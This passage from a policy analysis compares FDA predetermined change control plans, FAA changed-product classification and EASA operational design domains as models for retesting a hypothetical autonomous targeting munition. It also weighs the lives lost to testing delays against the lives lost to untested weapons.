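A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also stay within the "indications for use", which describe the condition and the patients the device is for, because the FDA would find most changes beyond these limits difficult to assess in advance. In one FDA example, a manufacturer must apply again because it wants its model to use data from patients outside the intended population. In another, a retrained hospital monitor can predict a patient's collapse before it begins, while the authorised version could only detect the onset. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because nobody had agreed on how to test a prediction.

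A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't lower a pass mark after seeing the results. Departing from the plan can make a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may then seek its seizure or an injunction.

This approach speeds up improvements to a device that already works for its stated purpose. Under these limits, it gives no general permission to use the device on new groups of patients to find out whether it works for them.

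### An unchanged device in a changed hospital

Under the ordinary rule, only a change to the device or its intended use can require a new submission. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines or starts treating many more elderly patients, that alone does not require the manufacturer of its diagnostic software to file one. Read narrowly, the Pentagon's directive has the same gap when an army sends an unaltered weapon into snow.

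In an invented example, a manufacturer tests software that flags signs of pneumonia on 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them from patients with the disease. The software flags 180 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, so its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 82 per cent. A hospital that supplied none of those images then runs its own study on 1,000 X-rays, 60 of them from patients with pneumonia.

| | Manufacturer's test | Hospital, if only the mix of patients differed | Hospital, as measured |
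|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 54 | 42 |
| Flagged wrongly | 40 | 47 | 94 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 82% | 53% | 31% |

The middle column is calculated from the manufacturer's error rates. The lower rate of pneumonia at this hospital would by itself have reduced precision to 53 per cent. Something else, perhaps older X-ray machines, must have caused the further fall to 31 per cent and the whole loss of recall. The hospital can separate these effects because doctors have established which patients had pneumonia.

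Researchers call this kind of study external validation when the test data come from a site that wasn't involved in development, and local validation when a site tests a system for its own use. The FDA prefers test data from several separate sites, which builds some external validation into the first approval. This can't guarantee performance at a hospital whose machines and patients are unlike those at any of the test sites.

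A change control plan can partly fill the gap. If the manufacturer names drift as a trigger for retraining, a change in the patients can start the approved process. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they update their devices, and asks how they will detect a decline in either for particular groups of patients. The statute lets the agency require notification when a device does not function as intended under the plan. A joint document by the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA also cites the principle that deployed models should be monitored.

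But a plan mostly permits changes rather than requiring them. The FDA would not count it as a deviation if a manufacturer never made the listed changes, and a manufacturer may sell an AI device without a plan. A duty to test would be more useful when the environment changes, but the FDA has only asked questions about this and has not yet settled on an answer.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) dealt with how AI devices perform once they are in use. The agency named changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and health-care infrastructure as possible causes of decline. It observed that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger further assessment, how hospitals and companies define a decline, and how they divide the work between automated monitoring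 and human experts. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The agency stressed that the request proposed no policy.

The FDA (2026) followed with a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, which it announced as a step towards regulating generative AI devices, which use models that can produce new text or images. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this paper isn't guidance either. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That approach depends on somebody finding errors quickly and being able to withdraw the device.

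The paper's ideas about evidence apply more easily to weapons. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA described several ways to confirm performance in real or realistic conditions, from tests on past patient data to full clinical trials. In shadow deployment, which falls between these, a system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital can compare the output with the eventual diagnosis without exposing patients to the system's mistakes. An army could do something similar by running the munition's targeting model on video from unarmed drones over the snow.

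The FDA may issue more guidance on AI soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### A plan for the munition

A plan written before the hypothetical munition was fielded would specify a test for each of the four changes it later met in its new theatre. The last column applies the FDA's limits to the army's case, treating the conditions in the original approval as the weapon's intended use.

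| Foreseen change | What the plan would allow | Test fixed in advance | Would it fit the FDA's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement camera | Any camera of the same type that meets a minimum specification, with retraining if needed | Film the same vehicles with both cameras and compare errors | Yes |
| Snow | Retraining on images of vehicles in snow | Fly over snow, with civilian and military vehicles, and report those results separately | Only if the first approval covered snow |
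| More civilian lorries | A higher score threshold, within a stated range | Calculate precision for the largest share of lorries that planners expect | Yes, if the approval covered such traffic |
| Decoys | Retraining on listed types of decoy | Run trials against decoys that a separate team has built | Yes for listed types, no for new ones |

Under the FDA's approach, the army in the snow row would have to test in snow before fighting there, whether its approval was narrow or broad. If the approval covered only summer farmland, the army would need a new one. If it covered land operations in general, the FDA would have expected the original test data to represent snow, and the summer flights would not have been enough. Because a broad approval requires broad testing, a programme office would gain much less from vague wording than it does under the directive.

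An army could still be stricter than the FDA by designing the snow test early but withholding approval until the test is done. Testers would agree on the flights, vehicles and pass marks during development, then carry out the test when a winter deployment became likely. Officials would have to approve the result, but they would not need to spend weeks arguing about what to measure.

Under the modification protocol, independent testers would control the test images, and any version that failed would be barred from use. Each munition would carry a record of its software version, and crews would keep the previous version ready to reinstall. Commanders would receive a revised statement of tested conditions with every update, which would help them use the weapon consistently with its testing, as the directive requires.

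The impact assessment would have to cover combinations of changes. Suppose the new camera passes its test over green fields, and the retrained model passes over snow with the old camera. Neither test covers the new camera over snow, which is the combination the army will use. Raising the score threshold to spare lorries may also cause the munition to miss more tanks, especially those half hidden by snow. The FDA asks manufacturers to test planned changes together as well as individually, and the army would need the same rule.

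The plan would also need a clause that FDA plans lack, because some of these changes do not alter the weapon. The clause could bar autonomous attacks over snow until the munition had passed the snow test, even if developers had not changed the software. Without it, an army could leave the model unchanged and claim that the plan did not apply.

### How far the comparison with hospitals holds

Hospitals usually find out whether a diagnosis was right, in many cases from a biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness, and the manufacturer can use those answers to retrain and test its model. But an army can seldom check what its munition hit. This is a serious problem because, as the ventilator example shows, a manufacturer can't use its plan if it can't establish the right answer by the agreed method.

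Defenders of the medical approach can reply that most of the answers should come from tests on vehicles the army has already identified. It can park its own lorries and captured armour in snow, and run the model in shadow mode over roads that its own troops control. Hospital records are imperfect too, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they will handle missing or uncertain diagnoses. This reply works well for testing before deployment but less well for monitoring, because roads held by friendly troops may carry different traffic from roads held by the enemy.

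A second difference is that an enemy deliberately tries to fool the model. Medical data drift because populations age and clinics buy new machines, but an enemy who learns that a munition has trouble recognising white vehicles will paint its vehicles white. The enemy could also learn from a list of foreseen changes which disguises the army had failed to consider. Test results become a weaker guide to performance too, because a model that recognises 95 per cent of vehicles in a fair sample may do far worse once the enemy has worked out which vehicles it misses and copied their appearance.

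The army can keep its list secret, which deals with the first part of that problem. The FDA's treatment of unlisted changes partly answers the rest. A change that is not in the plan goes back to the regulator, and an army could treat any new type of decoy the same way, suspending autonomous attacks in the affected area until testers had tried the model against it. An agreed retraining method would also let developers respond faster than if they had to negotiate each update. However, none of this helps until somebody notices the decoy, and a successful decoy goes unnoticed. The objection therefore still largely holds against any plan that relies on foresight alone.

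The FDA neither makes the devices nor treats the patients, whereas Pentagon officials review their own department's weapons. The FDA can also take a company to court for ignoring its approved plan. It recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must achieve, so doctors and competitors can see what the agency accepted. The Pentagon's reviews are private.

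Under a plan the FDA has approved, the manufacturer decides whether an update fits the plan, runs the tests and files the results in its own records. The FDA does not intend to re-examine the adequacy of changes that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer later applies for something else. Most of the protection comes from fixing the tests in advance, which the Pentagon could do without creating an outside regulator. Its independent testers could hold the plan and the test images, and a military service that wanted to lower a pass mark would have to ask them in writing. However, the testers and the service would both answer to the Secretary of Defense, who could order the testers to give way, whereas the FDA and a device manufacturer share no superior.

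## Aviation: approval within stated limits

A change control plan covers only the changes that someone anticipated. Aviation regulators deal with the rest by approving an aircraft only within written limits, such as a maximum weight and certain kinds of weather. Anything outside those limits is forbidden until someone shows that it is safe. A manufacturer that wants to alter the aircraft or widen its limits must compare the change with the assumptions behind the approval. If an army treated the munition this way and the approval did not cover snow, it could not use the munition over snow until someone showed that this was safe, even if nobody had explicitly ruled it out.

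### How the FAA classifies a change

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. According to a draft FAA circular (2009), the certificate includes the design, a data sheet and any limitations the agency has set.

Manufacturers often alter an approved aircraft rather than design a new one. The FAA (2000) described a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more existing designs with multiple changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) reports that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. The agency therefore adopted the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, which determines the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet.

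Regulators tighten the standards over the years, but an existing design can often keep the ones that applied when it was approved. The class of a change determines when the manufacturer can no longer use the older standards. The FAA's advisory circular AC 21.101-1B, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), gives guidance on the classes.

| Class | When it applies | What the applicant must do |
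|---|---|---|
| Minor (21.93) | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | Use a simplified approval procedure |
| Major, not significant (21.101) | An appreciable effect, but the aircraft's basic design and the assumptions behind its approval still hold | Show compliance, usually with the existing standards |
| Significant (21.101) | The basic design or the assumptions no longer hold | Meet the latest standards for the change and everything it affects, with some exceptions |
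| Substantial (21.19) | Most of the evidence for the old approval no longer applies | Apply for a new type certificate |

A significant change need not meet the latest standards if doing so would add little to safety or be impractical. The manufacturer proposes how to classify a change, but the FAA decides. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a service that decides its modified weapon needs no senior review may never have to justify that decision to anyone outside the service.

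Whether a change is classed as significant mainly determines which edition of the standards applies. A change classed as "not significant" can still require tests. For example, the FAA puts changes to a small aeroplane's ice protection system in this class, but the manufacturer must still certify the modified system.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" are no longer valid. The test about assumptions applies most directly to a targeting model, because the other two concern an aircraft's physical design.

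The FAA currently defines the assumptions as "the evaluations and decisions that led to the approval" of the product's characteristics, according to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). These assumptions include the flight envelope, the role or mission, the operating limitations and, if necessary, pilot training.

One of the circular's examples is close to the munition's case. A manufacturer wants to add ice detection and protection to an airliner that is not approved for icing conditions, so that it can fly in them. The FAA classes this as a significant change because it gives the aircraft a new operating envelope. Tests with clean wings cannot show how the aircraft handles with ice on them, just as summer tests of the munition cannot show how it performs over snow.

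The FAA also counts a wider operating envelope as a change to the product. The committee adds that a product can change functionally without changing physically. An army that followed this practice would have to review the munition for use in snow even if the munition were unaltered, whereas a narrow reading of the directive would not require a review.

In one of the circular's examples, an increase of more than 10 per cent in an airliner's design weight is significant because it invalidates the assumptions about loads on the structure. Earlier increases count too. In another example, a manufacturer proposes to add 5 per cent to an aircraft's weight after earlier increases of 4 and 3 per cent, neither of which brought in newer standards. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent, which would exceed the threshold for an airliner even though each increase alone would not.

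Retraining a targeting model produces no such figure to add up, so testers would have to compare the latest version's errors directly with those of the approved version. The FDA expects this comparison for devices with a change control plan.

An army should copy the FAA's reasoning rather than its list of examples. For small aeroplanes, the FAA lists installing an infrared camera as not significant, because the camera does not alter the aeroplane's basic certification. But a new camera could invalidate most of a targeting model's test results.

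### How limits reach the crew

Pilots find an aircraft's operating limits in its approved flight manual. 14 CFR 91.9 requires anyone operating a civil aircraft to comply with the limits in that manual and on the aircraft's markings and placards. In an in-flight emergency, a pilot may depart from the rules only as far as the emergency requires.

Armed forces approve their own aircraft for flight and have procedures for going beyond the published limits. In the US Navy, a unit that wants to fly in a configuration or condition outside the manual needs a separate flight clearance from the Naval Air Systems Command, whose engineers assess the request and can attach temporary limits. The engineers determine what the aircraft can safely do, even if the unit's commander has decided that the mission is worth flying.

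A similar arrangement for the munition would need a short approved document listing conditions that the crew can check before launch, such as snow cover, the area and the camera's part number. A commander who wanted to go further would ask an engineering authority for a temporary clearance. The directive already requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing, but it does not require anything this definite. (Whether commanders would keep to such a document in war is a separate question.)

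### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how this system can fail even when a manufacturer follows the rule. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, its fourth generation, in March 2017 as a change to the existing type. The size and placement of the MAX's new engines affected how it handled. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

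Two of the aircraft crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators suspected that MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft were about to stall, as DW reported in *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review published their findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. Boeing had first designed the MCAS software for tightening turns at high speed, but later modified it to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

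The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety work had not kept up with the software:

- Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessment or its analysis of what could happen if the function failed.
- Nobody evaluated the possible effects on the flight deck or identified the extra workload for the crew.
- Boeing reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking in enough detail that they suited the new one.
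- Nobody adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions. One was that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, and the crews in the two accidents did not act as Boeing had assumed.

Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft crew operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing staff, and its own engineers knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

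The review concluded that the changed product process had been followed, and did not find that Boeing had put the changes in the wrong class to avoid scrutiny. The process worked well for separate changes, but it did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, interactions between systems or the way people use them. Manufacturers had to assess the changed parts and the areas affected, but did not have to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The FAA's circular warned that changes made during a certification programme might require a fresh look at the standards, but this warning helps only if the people responsible know about the changes.

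A targeting model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose developers first use it to suggest targets to an operator and set a low score threshold because the operator will reject the mistakes. The army later lets the munition attack without an operator but keeps the threshold. The safety assessment depended on the operator, but an engineer who checked only for software changes would find nothing to reassess, because the software is identical.

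### What reform has changed so far

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 deals with changed products, and in 2024 the FAA set up the rulemaking committee to work on it. The committee reported in December 2024 and submitted its addendum in July 2026. Its proposals are not binding unless the FAA adopts them, and the FAA was still using the 2016 circular when the committee finished.

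The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee found that people struggled to apply the test about assumptions consistently, especially to changes that were not among the circular's examples. It also noted that some people thought officials used the test as a "wild card" to class changes as significant. The committee proposed a more concrete definition, in which the assumptions would be the defined operating conditions, environments, system behaviours and intended uses under which the manufacturer had shown compliance. Changes that could invalidate them include flight in icing conditions and a move from crewed to autonomous aircraft.

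This is a good description of what an approval for a targeting model should record. The second half of the definition would suit weapons less well. Under it, the assumptions fail only when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the manufacturer cannot reuse its original approach to showing compliance, for example because it needs new test methods. Testers can use the same method for the munition in snow as over farmland, so an army could argue that its approach still worked and its assumptions still held, even though it had measured all its error rates over green fields. The committee's icing example would count against that argument, but not decisively. A rule for targeting models should instead depend on whether the old test results still apply.

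A working group of international authorities objected to the committee's 2024 definition, partly because of how it treated the reuse and extrapolation of existing data, and called it ambiguous and potentially too restrictive. The committee thought the group had misunderstood one of the phrases, and revised the text. Engineers who have worked with the rule for years still disagree about when old evidence is no longer acceptable.

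### Operational design domains

Automated-driving engineers call an automated function's operating envelope its operational design domain, for example motorways in daylight and dry weather. A car must detect whether it is inside its domain, which the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes as a core challenge. The association, an industry body, offers map data that help a car detect regional, legal and environmental limits.

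The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the idea for machine learning and applies it at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain covers the part that contains the trained model. Both are necessary because the army could truthfully describe a munition as a winter weapon if its engine and wings worked at minus 20 degrees, even if its model had never processed an image of snow.

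In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA says the specifications should maintain the current level of safety. They concern civil aviation and would not bind an army.

A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September summarises the approach. Developers should use representative data and provide evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Regulators should ask what the limits of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, and how the developer will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment.

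EASA is less definite in the paper about what should happen when a system leaves its domain. It expects the people in charge to have a workable way to receive alerts, override the system and recover, but it does not prescribe a single response, such as switching the model off. This is reasonable given the range of uses, because a maintenance tool can stop giving advice, while an aircraft in flight needs something else to take over.

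The hardest case is a system that operates without human supervision. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An autonomous munition would belong in this category. With nobody to alert, it would need a safe default, such as breaking off the attack when the camera shows snow. Separate software would have to recognise the snow reliably, because a model can give a high score to a kind of picture it has never seen.

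The work of turning these principles into a specification is unfinished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the trained model. For the munition, the specification would have to define "winter" in terms that testers can measure, perhaps snow depth, the height of the sun and how much of each vehicle the snow covers.

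### The munition under aviation rules

The table sorts the munition's changes into the FAA's classes by analogy, on the assumption that the original approval covered temperate farmland in summer.

| Change | Nearest class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Significant | It is a new operating environment, like icing |
| Civilian lorries | Significant, or not, depending on the definition | Officials accepted the risk on the assumption of light traffic, but testers can reuse their method |
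| New camera of the same type | Not significant, if a comparison test finds the same errors | Most earlier results still apply |
| New camera that records heat instead of light | Substantial | Almost no earlier results apply |
| Decoys | None | Nobody has applied to change anything |

In the lorries row, the current definition leads to the safer answer. It counts the decisions behind the approval as assumptions, and officials accepted the munition's error rate for roads with few civilians. Under the committee's proposal, the army could argue that testers needed only to recalculate precision for the new traffic. That would be adequate if somebody did the calculation and stopped the deployment when the result was poor.

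After a significant change, the munition would have to meet the latest test standards. For example, if the army had approved it before testers began to keep an independent set of images, it would now have to meet that requirement for everything the snow affected. This gives an army a reason to keep its older weapons up to date, and a programme office a reason to argue that a change is not significant.

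The FAA evaluates related changes together but assesses an unrelated change on its own. Under this rule, if the army replaced the camera only because the supplier had stopped making the old one, the new camera and the move to snow would count as unrelated changes. Reviewers could then approve each without anyone testing them together. The 2019 review recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

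The classes do not cover decoys because the process starts when an applicant proposes a change. Regulators have other powers when an assumption proves false in service. Nine days after the Indonesian crash, the FAA ordered changes to the limits and procedures in the MAX's flight manual, but a second MAX crashed four months later. Three days after the second crash, the agency prohibited flights of the aircraft in the United States. An army that discovered a new decoy would do better to suspend autonomous attacks at once, because a warning to crews cannot change how a munition selects targets after launch.

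### Stable air and a changing battlefield

Critics can object that aviation limits work because the physical laws of flight don't change. Engineers know how the load on a wing grows with weight, so a 10 per cent threshold set years ago still makes sense today. But an enemy adapts to a weapon, so a list of approved conditions for that weapon could be out of date within weeks. Crews who trusted the list might then be less careful than crews with no list at all.

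Supporters of the aviation approach can reply that a written limit only records what testers have shown, so it does not have to predict the future. Rapid change in the enemy's behaviour is a reason to approve the weapon for narrower conditions or a shorter time. Aviation also depends on human behaviour, which is less regular than physics. A central assumption that failed on the 737 MAX was about how pilots would respond when the controls became heavy.

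The reply is convincing for conditions that a crew can observe. Soldiers can see snow, read a date and check which camera a munition carries, much as a pilot can read an airspeed indicator. But no instrument shows the share of decoys among the vehicles ahead. The approval could require a recent intelligence report on enemy decoys or expire after a few weeks, though either would be only a rough substitute for measuring the share of decoys. Narrow limits are also a bigger problem in war than in peacetime aviation. An airline can cancel a flight when ice is forecast, but an army under attack in winter may have no approved weapon for the place where it has to fight.

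## The case for testing less when delay costs lives

Advocates of less testing worry most about an army that is under attack in winter and has no weapon approved for snow. They accept that a munition that hasn't been tested in snow may kill civilians in lorries. But soldiers can also die while the munition waits for tests, and the advocates argue that a rule on retesting should count those deaths too.

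### What delay costs

Soldiers without the munition usually have to use another weapon, which may be unguided artillery that cannot tell a lorry from a tank. A targeting model that mistakes some snow-covered lorries for armour could therefore kill fewer civilians than the weapon the army would otherwise fire. A rule based only on whether the munition meets its pass mark leaves out this comparison.

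The enemy may also change its methods before a test is finished. Suppose testers spend six weeks copying the enemy's decoys and flying the munition against them. In the fifth week, the enemy starts putting heaters inside its decoys so that they look warm to an infrared camera. The testers' report will be accurate, but only about decoys the enemy no longer uses. If the rule then requires another six-week test, the army could spend the whole war testing the munition and never use it.

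Testers and test ranges are scarce as well. A rule that requires new flights whenever the fields change colour takes staff away from testing in snow. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A smaller office can supervise fewer retests, so a strict rule would now cause longer queues. (Critics can fairly answer that the Pentagon could hire more testers.)

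Advocates also think that officials are too cautious by default. An official may face an inquiry for approving a weapon that then kills a family, but few people blame officials when soldiers die because a weapon arrived late. On this view, a good rule also holds officials accountable for delay.

### Speed as Pentagon policy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted much of this reasoning in an AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January. The strategy lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the board might be able to waive its testing requirements, which the directive's own waiver leaves in place. This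 is uncertain because the strategy does not mention the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and takes part in the senior review before formal development.

The strategy calls for the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline applies to commercial models, not the vision model inside a munition. But if a command post used a commercial model to rank targets, testers would have less than a month to examine each new version while engineers were also installing it.

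Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy estimates neither risk, and the claim could easily hold for some weapons but not others. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he has also said the Pentagon now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

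An earlier order, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), exempted the two smallest groups of drones, with few exceptions, from requirements on airworthiness and on material release, the process for deciding that equipment is ready to issue to troops. Lighter airworthiness rules make sense for small drones because they do less damage when they crash. But a small drone with an explosive charge can mistake a lorry for a tank as easily as a large one can, so size is a poor basis for deciding whether to test target recognition.

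The counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 has the most detailed rules. It followed a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases and a January advisory, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Besides limiting repeated safety reviews, the memo has several provisions that affect testing, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov:

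- If another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a configuration, use or test result, officials must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat.
- If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
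- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

Neither ExecutiveGov nor the department's release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer carried, mentions a signed explanation for approvals. An official who is unsure whether old test results apply therefore has less paperwork if he approves than if he refuses. Advocates would reply that this offsets officials' existing caution. The release also says that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members, or change the rules on operational use.

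Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The changes Vincent reported concern which lawyers coordinate reviews and receive the results, not when a service must repeat a test. The copy also instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

### When the use is the same but the place is different

The memo bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same "use case", but neither account of the memo defines that term or mentions terrain, weather or civilian traffic.

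Suppose the army tests an automatic anti-drone gun at a desert base, where small drones stand out against a clear sky, then moves it to a base on a foggy coast with thousands of gulls. The gun, its software and its job stay the same. If "use case" means only the job, the army is not allowed to repeat the review. If it includes the conditions, the coast is a new use case and the army is allowed to repeat it. It is unclear whether the exception for a material change that creates a new risk applies, because the gulls are a new risk but nobody has changed the gun. An official who wants another review may also have to show that the risk is new, which may be impossible without the tests he is asking for.

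A weapons safety review mainly looks for hazards such as accidental firing, explosions or a laser beam that could blind someone. Many of these are the same at every base, so repeating the whole review would waste time. The rule is reasonable for those hazards, but following it does not show that the gun can tell a drone from a gull.

The provision on shared test results is more relevant to target recognition. It applies to commanders who face "the same threat", and the two bases may well face the same type of drone. But precision also depends on what else is in the sky, and the desert tests included no gulls. Sharing results would still save time if testers recorded the conditions, because the coastal commander could see what was missing and request only that test. The task force could keep such records, since the memo makes it a repository for "technical data, common hazard assessments,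 approved mitigation measures, and threat intelligence" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

However, the task force that coordinates safety reviews also has an interest in getting unmanned weapons into service, because it answers to an office that oversees their fielding. The Department of War's June 2026 memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put the task force's missions and funding under that office's manager.

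An incident in February 2026 shows how much the surroundings can matter. Border agents at Fort Bliss in Texas used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon on metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug-cartel drones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article. They had not coordinated with the FAA, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The article does not attribute the mistake to a targeting model, so the incident is not evidence that software failed. But a test that used only drones would not have shown whether the agents or a model could recognise a balloon.

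### When waiting saves lives and when it costs them

The argument about delay is a comparison of expected harms, which simple arithmetic can make clearer. The figures below are invented. Suppose the munition would save 2 lives a week in the winter theatre if its targeting model works in snow. If the model is faulty there, the munition saves nobody and wrongly kills 8 people a week. Let p be the chance that the model is faulty. Using the munition before a test is better than waiting if

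(1 − p) × 2 > p × 8

Using the munition during the test saves more lives than it loses, on average, when p is below 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, it saves an average of 1 life a week (1.8 saved minus 0.8 lost). At 40 per cent, it loses an average of 2 lives a week (1.2 saved minus 3.2 lost). The length of the test is not in the formula, so it does not affect whether the army should use the munition in the meantime. A longer test only extends the same weekly gain or loss.

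The length of the test affects how useful the result will be. The table shows the expected number of lives saved before the enemy changes its decoys and the old results no longer apply, compared with never using the munition. A minus sign means lives lost. The table assumes that a test always finds any fault that exists and that the army then withdraws the munition.

| Chance of a fault, and time until the enemy changes | Wait for a six-week test | Use now during a six-week test | Use now without a test | Wait for a one-week test |
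|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, ten weeks | 7.2 | 13.2 | 10 | 16.2 |
| 40%, ten weeks | 4.8 | −7.2 | −20 | 10.8 |
| 10%, five weeks | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 40%, five weeks | 0 | −10 | −10 | 4.8 |

In the top row, the advocates of speed are right that approval should not wait for the six-week test. Waiting saves 7.2 lives on average, whereas interim approval while the test runs saves 13.2. The test is still worth finishing, because approval without it saves only 10.

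When the chance of a fault is 40 per cent, an interim approval is expected to lose lives rather than save them. The bottom row also shows a limit to the argument about outdated tests. The six-week test finishes a week too late to help, but using the munition without it still leads to a loss of 10 lives, because the munition is no safer when its test result is outdated.

A one-week test does better than the other options in every row, provided it is as good as the longer one. If it missed half of all faults, the 10.8 lives saved in the second row would become 3.6 lives lost, because the army would keep using some faulty munitions for nine weeks.

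The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody knows p, the chance of a fault in snow, before the test. The memo permits interim approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk, which in effect requires p to be small. That is sensible if the tests covered similar conditions, but the summer flights over farmland cannot show whether p is 10 per cent or 40. The number of lives saved is also uncertain, and may be close to zero if the army has another suitable weapon.

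The case for speed is strongest for the weapons the memo covers. A drone has nobody on board, so shooting down the wrong one usually does less harm than attacking the wrong lorry, and a base under drone attack needs protection at once. The main exception is shooting down a passenger aircraft by mistake, which could kill more than a hundred people. Even a very small chance of that could outweigh the benefit of early use. It would be wrong to extend the memo's approach to the munition without redoing the calculation.

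### Faster tests and tests in combat

How long conditions last matters to the argument. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he cited Ukraine as a lesson in the need to adapt systems quickly as the battlefield changes. The Military Times account of the speech gives no figure for how often drone software changes in Ukraine. Such a figure alone would not show how long recognition tests remain useful. Developers might update a drone's radio every fortnight to escape jamming without altering how it recognises vehicles, and the old recognition tests would still be useful. If the enemy changed its decoys every fortnight, a six-week recognition test would be too slow even if the software stayed the same.

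A December 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office supports faster testing more than it supports less testing. It found that Pentagon policies did not fully match four practices used by leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using digital models of a product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reported that the Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one. It called for test plans to include a process for getting continuing feedback from users, which is one of the few ways to learn that a weapon has started to fail in a new place.

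The same article reports that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. These averages cover whole programmes, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from testing, let alone retesting. Some delays have nothing to do with the amount of testing required. For example, Air Force officials working on a new training jet had trouble getting data promptly and transferring large files.

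Simulation could also shorten tests, and the January strategy includes a project called Ender's Foundry to speed up simulation. For the munition, engineers could in a day generate thousands of images of lorries under snow. They would still need some real winter images to check that the simulated snow matched real snow as the camera records it.

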